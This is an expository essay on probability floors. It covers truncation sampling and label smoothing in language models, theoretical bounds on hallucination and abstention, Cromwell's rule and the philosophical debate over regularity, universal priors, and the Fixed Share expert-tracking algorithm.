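Such accidents are likely in long texts even when each bad token is extremely improbable. Suppose 50,000 tokens would be wrong at each step, and each has a probability of 1 in 100 million. Together they have a probability of 0.05 percent. The chance of avoiding all of them for 1,000 steps is 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 61 percent, so a 1,000-token text has about a 39 percent chance of including at least one.

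| Length of text | Chance of at least one bad token |
|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 5% |
| 1,000 tokens | 39% |
| 10,000 tokens | 99.3% |

To keep the chance of generating a bad token at 1 percent over 10,000 tokens, each bad token would need a probability of about 2 in 100 billion. Training on log loss does little to push probabilities that low, because moving 0.05 percent of the probability to bad tokens adds only about 0.0005 nats per token, or half a nat over a 1,000-token text.

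### Removing the floor before sampling

Programs that generate text usually deal with this by truncation. At each step they set the probabilities of the least likely tokens to zero, rescale the rest to add up to 1, and sample. Hewitt and colleagues describe truncation as an attempt to undo the smoothing by recovering the set of words that P* allows.

Top-p sampling, a popular rule, keeps the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least p, often 0.9 or 0.95. It can delete words that are clearly possible. After the prompt "Donald", the model GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so with p = 0.95 the rule keeps only "Trump" and removes every other surname.

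Epsilon sampling, which Hewitt and colleagues propose, keeps every word with a probability above a fixed threshold ε, such as 0.0003. That fixes the "Donald" problem but fails when many continuations are reasonable. If 10,000 words were equally likely after "The", each would have a probability of 0.0001 and fall below the threshold. Their preferred rule, eta sampling, therefore lowers the threshold when the distribution is spread out:

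η = min(ε, √ε × exp(−h)).

Here h is the entropy of the model's distribution, a measure of how spread out it is, and exp(−h) is the probability each word would have in a uniform distribution with the same entropy. With ε = 0.0009 and 10,000 equally likely words, η is 0.000003, so the rule keeps all of them. After "Donald", η stays at 0.0009.

The theory behind the rule is weaker than the rule. If λ is at least 0.8, the vocabulary has 50,000 words and Q is nearly uniform, no impossible word can have a probability much above 4 in a million. Yet the lowest threshold Hewitt and colleagues tried for epsilon sampling was 0.0001, 25 times as high. Either the model's errors are far from uniform or the rule also deletes many good words. Eta sampling also assumes that models have less smoothing where the distribution is more spread out, which they call probably their most tenuous assumption.

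In their tests, the rules got similar scores on an automatic measure of text quality. Human raters who compared the ends of long documents preferred eta sampling to top-p by 53 percent to 40 percent. The researchers also gave GPT-2 large prompts that ended in a repeated phrase. The model kept repeating itself in 47 percent of cases under top-p, 26 percent under eta and 23 percent under epsilon. But deleting plausible alternatives helped top-p when the prompt asked for the capitals of countries, where only one answer is right. Top-p allowed only that answer, while the other two rules also allowed wrong ones.

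Top-p remained common in 2025. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, two widely used open-weight models, chose a top-p of 0.95 and a temperature of 0.6 for reasoning tasks. Temperature divides every score before the softmax, so a value below 1 shrinks small probabilities without making them zero. If one token has nearly all the probability, a temperature of 0.6 reduces another token's probability from 1 in 100 million to about 5 in 100 trillion. In the example above, the chance of a bad token in a 1,000-token text would fall from 39 percent to about 2 in a million. Many open-source tools also offer min-p, which keeps tokens with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyzed the evidence for min-p in 2025 and found no advantage over older rules when all were tuned equally.

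Truncation is unsuitable for scoring text, because a document containing even one word that truncation removed would again have infinite log loss. It can also stop a model from mentioning rare names and topics. Practitioners usually keep the floor for training and evaluation and remove it only for generation.

### A floor on the training targets

Label smoothing sets a floor on the probabilities in a network's training targets. Normally the target gives the correct answer a probability of 1 and every other answer 0. Smoothing mixes this target with a uniform distribution. With four possible answers and a mixing weight of 0.1, the correct answer gets 0.925 and each wrong answer 0.025. Without smoothing, the loss keeps falling as the correct answer's score rises further above the others, so training keeps pushing the network toward greater confidence, without limit. With the smoothed targets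 in this example, the loss is lowest when the correct answer's score is about 3.6 higher than each wrong answer's.

A network that matched the smoothed targets perfectly would be underconfident. Smoothing can still improve calibration because real networks tend to be overconfident, especially after instruction tuning, which teaches a language model to follow requests. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) tuned several models with and without smoothing, using a mixing weight of 0.1, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The table gives results for one of their three tuning datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers grouped by confidence.

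| Model | Calibration error, unsmoothed | Calibration error, smoothed | Accuracy, unsmoothed | Accuracy, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.096 | 0.028 | 60.0% | 60.3% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.050 | 0.012 | 65.1% | 64.6% |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.341 | 0.020 | 53.3% | 53.1% |

The benefit was much smaller for LLaMA3 models with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues argue that these models can't become very overconfident. They prove that the entropy of a softmax output has a lower limit, which rises with the size of the vocabulary and falls as the network's internal representation gets larger. A small network with a large vocabulary therefore has a built-in entropy floor, so label smoothing has less to correct. Gemma2-2B doesn't fit this pattern, since it is small and has a very large vocabulary but improved the most. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a cap on the model's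 scores, which is puzzling because, by the same formula, a cap should make a model less able to concentrate its probability.

The improvement carries over to languages absent from the tuning data. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tested models on two exams covering 29 and 42 languages. On the 42-language exam, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a calibration error of 0.023 before tuning, 0.071 after ordinary tuning and 0.032 after tuning with label smoothing. Smoothing therefore prevented most of the increase in error. The researchers also warn that heavy smoothing can reduce accuracy.

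A limitation of label smoothing is that it uses the same floor for every example. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) notes that the method ignores how much human annotators disagree. A photograph that every annotator calls a cat gets the same floor as one on which they split six to four.

A more serious problem arises when a system uses confidence to decide which questions to leave to a human. This requires wrong answers to have lower confidence than right ones, whatever the average confidence. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found that label smoothing consistently made this ranking worse in image tasks. When they required an error rate of 1 percent on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, the smoothed models had to reject almost every image. In a street scene,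 a smoothed and an unsmoothed model both mistook part of the sidewalk for road, the smoothed model with high confidence and the unsmoothed model with much less.

This is surprising, because mixing with a uniform distribution keeps probabilities in the same order. The effect comes from how the network learns. If its preferred answer is correct with probability q, smoothing with weight α over K categories lowers the target for that answer by α(q − 1/K). With α = 0.1 and 1,000 categories, the reduction is about 0.1 for an answer that is certainly right and 0.03 for one that is right 30 percent of the time. Training therefore lowers confidence most on the answers most likely to be right. A network that fitted its targets perfectly would still rank answers correctly, but real networks fit some examples much better than others. Xia and colleagues repaired most of the damage by rescaling the scores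 after training.

### Why a well-calibrated model makes false statements

Hallucinations are plausible but false statements from a language model. A model that gives every possible text a nonzero probability will sometimes produce them, but they could be extremely rare if this floor were the only cause. Kalai and Vempala (2024) show in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that good calibration can make them common.

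Their theory concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody could work out from other facts. It assumes that every training document is true, contains at most one such fact and is drawn independently from an unchanging source. The model generates text without a prompt. The theory also assumes that false statements vastly outnumber true ones and that the training data don't indicate which unseen statements are true. Calibration here means that statements the model generates with a given probability have, on average, the same probability in the source.

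Under these assumptions, with at least 99 percent probability,

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300F/H − 7/√n.

M is the number of facts that appear exactly once in training divided by n, the number of training documents. C is the model's miscalibration, F is the number of true facts, and H is the number of possible false ones. M appears because it is the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass, the share of future facts that training didn't include. A calibrated model has to put about that much probability on statements that weren't in its training data. Since it has no way to separate the true ones from the false, and nearly all are false, almost all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

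Suppose M is 20 percent, there are a million training documents, and false statements outnumber true ones by a million to one. A perfectly calibrated model would then hallucinate in at least 19.3 percent of its statements of this type.

The bound does not apply to facts that appear many times in training, such as the titles of well-known books, or to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. Models make mistakes about both, but for other reasons. Kalai and Vempala stress that hallucination is not inevitable, because developers can give up some calibration in later training. They point to GPT-4, which became less calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after a stage of training meant partly to reduce hallucination.

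Truncated sampling doesn't solve this problem. A model with no information about a person's birthday should give each month a probability of about 1 in 12 and each day about 1 in 30. Both are far above any threshold epsilon sampling would use, so the program will still write a date, and the date will nearly always be wrong.

### Whether giving up calibration helps

In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) argue that what forces a model to hallucinate is the probability it puts on statements that were not in its training data, which they call its innovation rate. They keep most of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, including that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but don't require the model to be calibrated.

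One half of the argument is immediate. All the training statements are true, so any false statement must be new. For the other half, suppose there are at most F true facts and U unseen statements. Each unseen statement is then true with a probability of at most F/U. On average, therefore, at least a share 1 − F/U of the innovation rate falls on false statements. Das and Srivastava also prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

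hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − F/(δU)).

If F/U is 1 in 1,000 and δ is 0.05, at least 98 percent of the new statements are false. More training data doesn't change this as long as the model keeps producing new statements. Miscalibration therefore helps only if it moves probability from unseen to seen statements. Only a model that never says anything new avoids hallucination entirely, and a softmax model without truncation always has some chance of saying something new.

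The result depends heavily on its assumptions. A true statement missing from the source counts as a hallucination, and the model can't infer new truths from old ones, which is much of what people want a language model to do. The experiments are also small. Das and Srivastava trained n-gram models on 2,350 customer reviews and had a human and four language models judge whether each generated text could be a review. The share judged not to be reviews closely tracked the innovation rate, but a text that couldn't be a review is more like nonsense than a false fact.

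Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested directly whether worse calibration reduces hallucination. They trained small neural language models on invented biographies and made them overconfident by repeating some examples. In T5-Small, repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times near the end of training cut the hallucination rate by roughly 40 percent, while the model's accuracy at completing prompts barely changed. Without the repetition, accuracy continued to improve slowly, but the hallucination rate stayed higher.

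The effect depended on the model and the timing. Late repetition increased hallucination in two GPT-2 models, while early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10 percent. Repeating examples at both stages had little or no effect in any model. Miao and Kearns think the method works by moving probability towards facts the model has learned well, as Das and Srivastava's theory would require. The method may also make the model output the repeated facts too often. Giving up calibration can reduce hallucination, but making a model overconfident at random does so unreliably.

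### Letting the model say "I don't know"

Abstaining lets a model avoid false statements without repeating its training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the earlier bound to models that respond to prompts and can answer "I don't know". Roughly, a model's error rate when generating answers is at least twice its error rate when telling correct answers from incorrect ones, minus a term for calibration and a term that is small when wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones.

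For birthdays, the theory again ties the minimum error rate to the share of facts seen once. If training included a billion examples and 20 percent of birthdays appeared exactly once, a calibrated model would give a wrong date at least 19 percent of the time. The calibration term is usually small after the first stage of training, because if the model gave too much or too little total probability to its likelier answers, rescaling them would reduce the log loss. A model that never errs on such questions must therefore be badly calibrated in this sense. Such a model is easy to build, since it could look up a fixed list of questions in a database, use a calculator for sums and answer "I don't know" to everything else. But it would predict ordinary text poorly, and that is the task that requires the floor.

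Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist through later training because most tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Someone who guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point and loses nothing by being wrong. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question include a confidence target t, with one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. With a target of 0.9, the penalty is nine points, and a random guess at a birthday loses 8.97 points on average.

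This scheme only works if a model's confidence separates its reliable answers from its doubtful ones. Label smoothing made that separation worse in Xia and colleagues' image models, so a floor that improves average calibration could make abstention less reliable.

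## Cromwell's rule and the dispute over zero belief

Smoothing keeps a language model from giving zero probability to words it has not yet seen. Statisticians give similar advice about hypotheses, which Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, a page by a Cambridge University group, states the rule as never giving a probability of 1 to anything that logic cannot show to be true, or 0 to anything that logic cannot show to be false.

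The name comes from a letter that Oliver Cromwell wrote to the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland on 3 August 1650. After the English executed Charles I, the Scots had accepted his son as king, and the Assembly believed that its support for him agreed with the Word of God. Cromwell, camped with his army outside Edinburgh, begged its members to "think it possible you may be mistaken". They did not change their minds, and a month later he defeated the Scottish army at Dunbar.

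Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* quotes Lindley's example from *Making decisions* (1985). He advised readers to leave a little probability, perhaps 1 in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese. Someone who starts at zero would have to stay at zero even if astronauts came back with samples of the cheese.

### How much evidence a small prior needs

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

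new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out that odds of zero stay at zero when multiplied by any finite ratio. A prior (starting probability) of 1 in a million means odds of 1 to 999,999, so evidence with a ratio of 999,999 raises the probability to one half.

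| Prior | Likelihood ratio needed to reach one half | Number of independent observations with a ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | 20 |
| 1 in a trillion | about a trillion | 40 |
| 0 | no finite ratio is enough | no number is enough |

Suppose a laboratory test identifies a sample as cheese 90 percent of the time if the moon is cheese and 1 percent of the time if it is rock. Each positive test multiplies the odds that the moon is cheese by 90. If the probability starts at 1 in a million, three positive tests raise it to 42 percent and a fourth raises it to 98.5 percent.

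This assumes that the mistakes are independent. If the moon is rock but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hoaxer has replaced every sample with cheese, the combined ratio can never exceed 1,000. The probability of a cheese moon then stays below 0.1 percent however many samples the laboratory tests. A small prior probability can grow large only if the evidence is strong enough, and repeating a test that could be wrong in the same way every time adds little evidence.

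A prior can also assign a probability of zero to a hypothesis when it seems to rule nothing out. Laplace's rule of succession uses a uniform prior over p, the daily chance of a sunrise, which gives each exact value, including p = 1, a probability of zero. A learner with this prior can never come to believe that the sun always rises. After n sunrises, it gives m more in a row a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which falls towards zero as m grows. Even after Laplace's 1.8 million sunrises, it gives a probability of about one half to at least one failure in the next 1.8 million days.

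Now suppose the learner gives a prior probability of one millionth to the law that the sun always rises. The law gives n sunrises in a row a probability of 1, while the uniform prior gives them 1/(n + 1), so the likelihood ratio in favor of the law is n + 1. The law reaches even odds after about a million days, or 2,700 years, and a probability of 64 percent after 1.8 million days.

### A starting probability and a fixed floor

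Cromwell's rule requires only that the starting probability be above zero. It doesn't limit how far evidence can then lower it. If ten tests in a row identify moon samples as rock, the probability of a cheese moon falls from 1 in a million to about 1 in 9 quadrillion. With a fixed floor of 1 in a million, a learner's probability would stay at 1 in a million after all ten tests.

The two policies also add different amounts to the learner's log loss. Setting aside one millionth of the prior for a false hypothesis adds at most about a millionth of a nat in total, however many predictions the learner makes, because the combined prediction gives any sequence of events at least 0.999999 times the probability that the other hypotheses give it. A fixed floor of one in a million on an event that never happens adds about a millionth of a nat per prediction, or about one nat per million predictions.

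A fixed floor on hypotheses also makes the order of the evidence matter. Suppose a learner starts a hypothesis at a probability of one half and may not go below 0.1 percent or above 99.9 percent. It sees 20 observations that each halve the odds, then 20 that each double them. Bayes' rule returns the probability to exactly one half, because the evidence cancels out. The floored learner drops to 0.1 percent, stays there until the evidence reverses, then climbs to 99.9 percent. If the same observations arrive in the opposite order, it ends at 0.1 percent.

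A bookmaker who knows about the floor can exploit it. Suppose the learner gives A a probability of 1 in a million if B occurs, but its floor will raise this to 1 in 1,000 once B has occurred. The bookmaker buys a ticket from the learner for a tenth of a cent that pays $1,000 if A is true. If B does not occur, the bet is cancelled and the learner refunds the price. If B does occur, the learner will buy the ticket back for $1. The bookmaker gains 99.9 cents if B occurs and breaks even otherwise. Adding a small bet against B at the learner's odds makes the profit certain. Some learners are nevertheless designed to restore a floor at every step, because the best hypothesis may change over time.

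Ordinary Bayesian learning can also produce new zeros. A two-headed coin cannot land tails, so a single tail reduces the probability that the coin has two heads to zero. If the learner misread the toss, no later run of heads can correct the mistake. A fixed floor would solve this problem, but so would allowing for misreadings. If the learner misreads one toss in 1,000, a recorded tail multiplies the odds that the coin is two-headed rather than fair by 0.002 instead of zero, and nine more heads bring the odds back to about where they were.

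The philosopher David Lewis applied the ban on zeros only to a learner's starting probabilities and accepted that some would later fall to zero. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, finds this restriction hard to justify. A learner can foresee that it will sometimes become certain of something false, so it has the same reason to stay open to correction later as at the start.

### The case for regularity

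Regularity is the philosophical thesis that every possible proposition should have a probability above zero. Its meaning depends on what counts as possible. Hájek points out in *Staying Regular?* that logic alone does not rule out "Clinton is the number 17", yet a reasonable person can give it a probability of zero. The most plausible version therefore applies only to propositions the person is not certain are false.

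Lewis's main argument was that anyone who assigns a claim zero probability and follows Bayes' rule can't be moved by evidence for it. In *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, Easwaran (2014) replies that this depends on how one defines conditional probability, the probability of A given B. The usual definition divides the probability of A and B together by the probability of B, so it is undefined when B has a probability of zero. Karl Popper and others instead treated conditional probability as basic, rather than defining it by division. Under this approach, if a dart lands at a random point on a line from 0 to 1, the exact point 0.5 has a probability of zero before the throw, but someone who learns that the dart landed there can raise it to 1.

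Easwaran's reply works for the dart example but not for the moon example. Even on Popper's approach, only evidence that had a probability of zero can raise another probability from zero. Samples that look like cheese have a probability above zero even if the moon is rock, because of hoaxes and laboratory errors. A learner who gives the cheese hypothesis a probability of zero therefore still cannot raise it after seeing such samples. Easwaran defends zeros only for propositions so specific that any positive number would be too high.

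Brian Skyrms also defended regularity, using an argument about bets. If a person's probability for A is zero, then $0 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true. Someone who sells the ticket at that price can lose a dollar and cannot gain anything. This is a bad deal for anyone who thinks A is possible, although it does not guarantee a loss as a Dutch book does.

Easwaran accepts that the person should refuse to sell, but denies that this requires a positive probability. The person should choose the option with the higher expected value, but if the two are equal, they can break the tie with another fact, such as that selling could lose them money but never gain them any. Hájek compares getting nothing with getting a free ticket that pays a million dollars if the dart lands exactly on 0.5. Both have an expected value of zero, yet the ticket is clearly better. Hájek concludes that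 the standard theory of expected utility needs revision.

Another argument for regularity is that a possible event seems more likely than an impossible one, so the two should not have the same probability. Easwaran answers that a full description of a person's beliefs includes both probabilities and a list of the possibilities the person leaves open. The dart's landing on 0.5 is on that list, but a contradiction is not.

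This answer is harder to turn into a complete theory of which events are more likely than others. Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, proves that four claims cannot all be true: rational probabilities are real numbers; comparisons of confidence depend only on these numbers and on how the sets of possibilities are related; a higher conditional probability means more confidence; and two particular rankings of the events in an infinite lottery are both rational. Philosophers who give up regularity have defended versions of the first three.

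### Why infinitely many possibilities cause trouble

Regularity conflicts with standard probability theory when there are too many possibilities. Consider a set of outcomes of which exactly one will happen. At most one can have a probability above 1/2, at most two above 1/3, and in general fewer than n above 1/n, because n such probabilities would total more than 1. Every positive number is above 1/n for some whole number n, so one can list every outcome with a positive probability by writing down those above 1/2, then any others above 1/3, and so on. Each step adds only finitely many outcomes, and each of these outcomes appears after a finite number of steps.

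Mathematicians call a set countable if its members fit on such a list. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the points on a line do not fit on one. So almost every point where the dart could land must have probability exactly zero, whether or not the throw favors some parts of the line. Easwaran gives a more realistic example, the exact value of a physical constant. Measurements narrow it to a range, but the range still contains uncountably many values.

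Even in a countably infinite set, the members cannot all have the same positive probability. Greco describes a fair lottery in which any whole number can win. If every number has the same positive probability, however small, the probabilities of enough numbers will add up to more than 1. Assigning the numbers probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would keep the total at 1, but the lottery would no longer be fair.

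Lewis and Skyrms proposed using infinitesimals, numbers above zero but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. In the 1960s the mathematician Abraham Robinson had built a number system, the hyperreals, that contains infinitesimals and follows the ordinary rules of arithmetic. In 1969 Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg showed how to use it to give a positive probability to every point where the dart could land.

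In 2007 Timothy Williamson argued that an infinite run of heads cannot have an infinitesimal probability. Easwaran presents the argument with two fair coins. Someone tosses each coin once a second forever, starting the second coin one second after the first.

- Let x be the probability that the first coin always lands heads.
- The second coin goes through the same kind of infinite sequence, only later, so its probability of always landing heads should also be x.
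- From the second toss onward, the first coin's tosses match the second coin's one for one, at the same moments. The probability that these are all heads should therefore be x as well.
- For the first coin to land heads every time, its first toss must be heads, with a probability of 1/2, and so must all the rest. So x = x/2.

The only solution is x = 0, even if infinitesimals are allowed. A defender of regularity must therefore say that one of the two matching sequences is more likely than the other, although they differ only in when they start or which coin is used. Ruth Weintraub has accepted this consequence, which is consistent but makes the probability of an infinite run of heads depend on something that seems irrelevant.

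### Problems with infinitesimal probabilities

Hájek describes the dispute as an arms race in which critics can add more possibilities whenever defenders of regularity add more numbers. For example, if the dart lands on a line that includes hyperreal points, each point lies inside intervals of every infinitesimal width, so its probability must be smaller than every infinitesimal. Pruss (2012), in *Cardinality and Bayesian regularity*, argues more generally by comparing the sizes of infinite sets. In Hájek's summary of the result, some possibility must get zero if there are more possibilities than numbers available as probabilities. Defenders can choose a new number system for each problem, but standard probability theory fixes the numbers before anyone specifies the possibilities.

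Easwaran's main objection is that infinitesimals are too precise to describe anyone's beliefs. If a person's probabilities depend on physical facts, and ordinary real numbers can describe all those facts, then some function must turn real numbers into the person's probabilities. But the usual axioms of set theory are not enough to prove that any function turns real numbers into infinitesimals unless they include the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain sets exist without giving a way to construct them. Easwaran argues that no physical process should need such a function, so nothing about a person's brain could determine which infinitesimal is their degree of belief.

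He concedes that someone could reject his assumptions about physics and the mind, though it would be odd to do so merely to preserve regularity. The link with the axiom of choice does not depend on those assumptions. In *Regular probability comparisons imply the Banach–Tarski paradox*, Pruss proves that anything like regular probabilities requires a weak version of the axiom that is still strong enough to prove that a ball can be cut up and reassembled into two balls, each the size of the original.

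Infinitesimals have a more basic defect for a learner. Multiplying an infinitesimal by any ordinary likelihood ratio gives another infinitesimal, so although favorable evidence raises a hypothesis's probability, no finite amount of ordinary evidence can raise it even to 1 in a trillion. Easwaran uses this fact against Lewis's charge of stubbornness, since a learner with an infinitesimal prior is just as hard to persuade as one with a prior of zero.

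Even with infinitesimals, some sets of points on the dart's line are so irregular that mathematicians cannot consistently assign them any probability. Hájek proves in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* that every assignment of probabilities has uncountably many "trouble spots", where a genuine possibility gets zero, an infinitesimal, a vague probability or none.

Hájek's other objection, in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, is that regularity conflicts with the Bayesian theory of rational action. As Greco explains it, the conflict arises because some coherent hypotheses involve gambles with infinite expected value. One such gamble pays $2 if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite.

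The hypothesis that a stranger will offer you this gamble if you drink tea is absurd but coherent. If it has any ordinary positive probability, drinking tea has an infinite expected value. The same reasoning gives coffee an infinite expected value, so the theory can no longer compare the two. Limiting how good any outcome can be would avoid the problem, and so would assigning zero probability to such hypotheses.

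Most of these difficulties disappear for a learner that records data to finite precision. A ruler marked in millimeters divides a one-meter line into 1,000 segments, and each can have a positive probability. Regularity does not work as a requirement on all conceivable possibilities, but that is no reason to assign zero probability to any hypothesis in a short list.

### Hypotheses that nobody has listed

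Greco's own objection to regularity is that people and computers can consider only a limited number of possibilities, and there are far more coherent hypotheses than anyone could list. This objection holds even if the number of hypotheses is finite. Thirty yes-or-no questions have about a billion combinations of answers, and 300 have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. In 1990 the computer scientist George Cooper proved that exact Bayesian calculation is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case.

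The exemption for logic is also less helpful than it looks. The philosopher David Christensen observed that even a person who has never made a mistake in balancing a checkbook cannot be certain of the next total. But standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of exactly 1, including those no one has proved. Logical induction is a method that can instead give unproved mathematical statements probabilities below 1.

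People therefore work with what the statistician Leonard Savage called small worlds, simplified versions of a problem that leave most possibilities out. A poker player considers the 52 standard cards, not the possibility that an opponent holds an "earl of quills". Greco argues that leaving a possibility out amounts to giving it zero probability, since the probabilities inside the model must add up to 1 and leave none for "none of the above".

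An obvious remedy is for the player to give some probability, perhaps 1 percent, to a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed hypotheses is true. But that probability is hard to update, because Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and the catch-all makes no definite prediction. A physicist can calculate what astronomers should see if Newton's theory is true, or if Einstein's is, but not if the true theory is one that nobody has thought of.

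The catch-all hypothesis doesn't specify how probable an observation is, and that missing number can greatly change the result. Suppose the listed hypotheses have a total probability of 99 percent, the catch-all has the remaining 1 percent, and a surprising observation has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the listed hypotheses taken together. If the observation has a probability of one half under the catch-all, seeing it raises the catch-all's probability from 1 percent to 83 percent. If the observation has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the catch-all, the catch-all's probability falls to 0.1 percent. The definition of the catch-all gives no reason to prefer either number.

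One way to avoid this problem is to have the catch-all treat all possible outcomes as equally likely. The learner's predictions then follow the mixture formula for a floor, with e equal to the current probability of the catch-all. Unlike a fixed floor, e changes with the evidence, and a rise is a useful warning that the listed hypotheses are predicting worse than blind guessing. But the missing theory's predictions may be nothing like blind guessing. Einstein's theory agrees with Newton's about almost everything astronomers can see, so a uniform catch-all would have given no warning before Einstein's theory was discovered.

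The catch-all's starting probability is also hard to determine from data. The Good-Turing estimate predicts how often a new species will turn up in a garden, because each bird is a fresh draw from the same source. The history of science provides no comparable sample of theories.

Decisions raise the same problem, because nobody can say what an action would be worth if the catch-all were true. Greco adds that small worlds contain other zero probabilities that a catch-all does not remove. The poker player's model may treat it as certain that calling a bet with the better hand wins the pot, but the loser could get angry and shoot the winner. A model detailed enough to cover every such outcome would be too large to use.

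Greco concludes that an open-minded person should be willing to replace the model when something unexpected happens, rather than give every possibility a probability in advance. This matches what scientists do when they invent a new theory. But the proposal is vague, as Greco admits, because nobody has a good account of how people choose their small worlds or when they should revise them. It also doesn't specify what probability the new hypothesis should get, and Bayes' rule cannot raise that probability from its previous value of zero.

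### Universal priors

A universal prior gives positive weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, including hypotheses that no person has thought of. Ray Solomonoff developed the idea in the 1960s. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts the next observation from the earlier ones. A program L bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so a 20-bit program gets about 1 in a million. The weights add up to at most 1 if the programming language ensures that no complete program is the beginning of another.

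Unlike a catch-all, each of these programs makes definite predictions, so Bayes' rule applies to all of them. The combined prediction gives any sequence of observations at least 2⁻ᴸ times the probability that an L-bit program gives it, so its total log loss exceeds that program's by at most L × ln 2 nats, however long the sequence. For a 1,000-bit program, the limit is 693 nats, or less than 0.001 nats per prediction over a million predictions. The learner doesn't need to know in advance which program is best.

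The number of programs is infinite but countable, so this does not conflict with the proof about positive probabilities. A program that predicts heads forever can be very short, so it starts with a fairly large weight. Williamson's argument does not rule this out, because it concerns a coin known to be fair, and a learner with a universal prior does not know whether its coin is fair. According to Arbital, all sensible universal priors so far seem to avoid assigning a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to any future observation, because they always include some hypothesis in which the future differs from the past.

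The weights depend on the programming language. Changing the language changes the length of each program by at most a fixed number of bits, which is the length of a translator between the two languages. This difference can decide the result after ten observations but hardly matters after a billion.

No computer can calculate the combined prediction exactly, which is a greater obstacle. Some programs run forever without producing an answer, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. Any practical version must therefore limit program length and running time. A learner limited to programs of 30 bits or fewer can include at most about a billion of them, and every hypothesis that needs a longer program starts with zero probability.

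## Keeping discarded hypotheses alive when the world changes

Even a learner with a complete list of hypotheses can go wrong if the best one changes over time. Suppose a learner combines forecasts from several sources, called experts. An expert can be a person, a formula or a program, and the learner sees only its forecasts. One inflation formula might do best in calm years and another after a shock. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, point out that the experts themselves may also change, for example by learning from their mistakes at different speeds.

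### Weighting experts by their record

The Bayesian approach starts with equal weights. After each round, the learner multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Its forecast is the weighted average of the experts' forecasts. As with a universal prior, there is a limit on how much its total log loss can exceed that of the best single expert. With K experts the limit is ln K, so with ten experts it is 2.3 nats, however many rounds there are.

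Suppose two experts, A and B, make predictions. For 1,000 rounds, A assigns probability 0.8 to what happens and B assigns it 0.4. Then they swap. At the swap, A's weight is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times B's, which is about 1 in 10³⁰¹. Each later round doubles B's odds, so B needs another 1,000 rounds to match A's weight. Until shortly before then, the learner predicts almost exactly as A does, and it loses about 693 nats compared with following B from the swap onward. If A's lead had lasted 1,100 rounds, B's weight would have been too small for a computer's standard number format, which would have rounded it to zero permanently.

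The ln K guarantee still holds in this example, because A and B have the same total loss after 2,000 rounds. But following either expert throughout is a poor benchmark when switching once would have done far better.

If the learner had held B's weight at 0.001, B would have needed only about ten rounds to catch up, since ten doublings multiply its odds by 1,024. While A is ahead, the floor makes the forecast slightly worse, 0.7996 instead of 0.8, which adds about 0.0005 nats of loss per round. Even if B gave zero probability to every outcome that occurred, the added loss would be only 0.001 nats per round, or one nat over 1,000 rounds.

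A much lower floor would work nearly as well. Holding B's weight at one in a million cuts the ongoing loss by a factor of a thousand and lengthens the recovery from 10 rounds to 20. This is because the loss is proportional to the floor and the recovery time depends only on the floor's logarithm.

### The Fixed Share algorithm

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, studied how to follow the best expert as it changes. Their Fixed Share algorithm has two steps in each round:

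1. Multiply each expert's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, and rescale. This is the Bayesian step. For other kinds of loss, the multiplier is exp(−ηℓ), where ℓ is the expert's loss and η sets how fast the weights react.
2. Take a fraction α of every expert's weight and divide the total equally among all K experts.

If w is an expert's weight after the first step, its weight after the second is

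w′ = (1 − α)w + α/K.

This is the mixture formula with e = α, applied to the experts' weights instead of to outcomes. No weight can fall below α/K. In the example with α = 0.001, that minimum is 0.0005. B's weight settles higher, at about 0.001, because each round halves it and then adds 0.0005.

### How the cost depends on the number of switches

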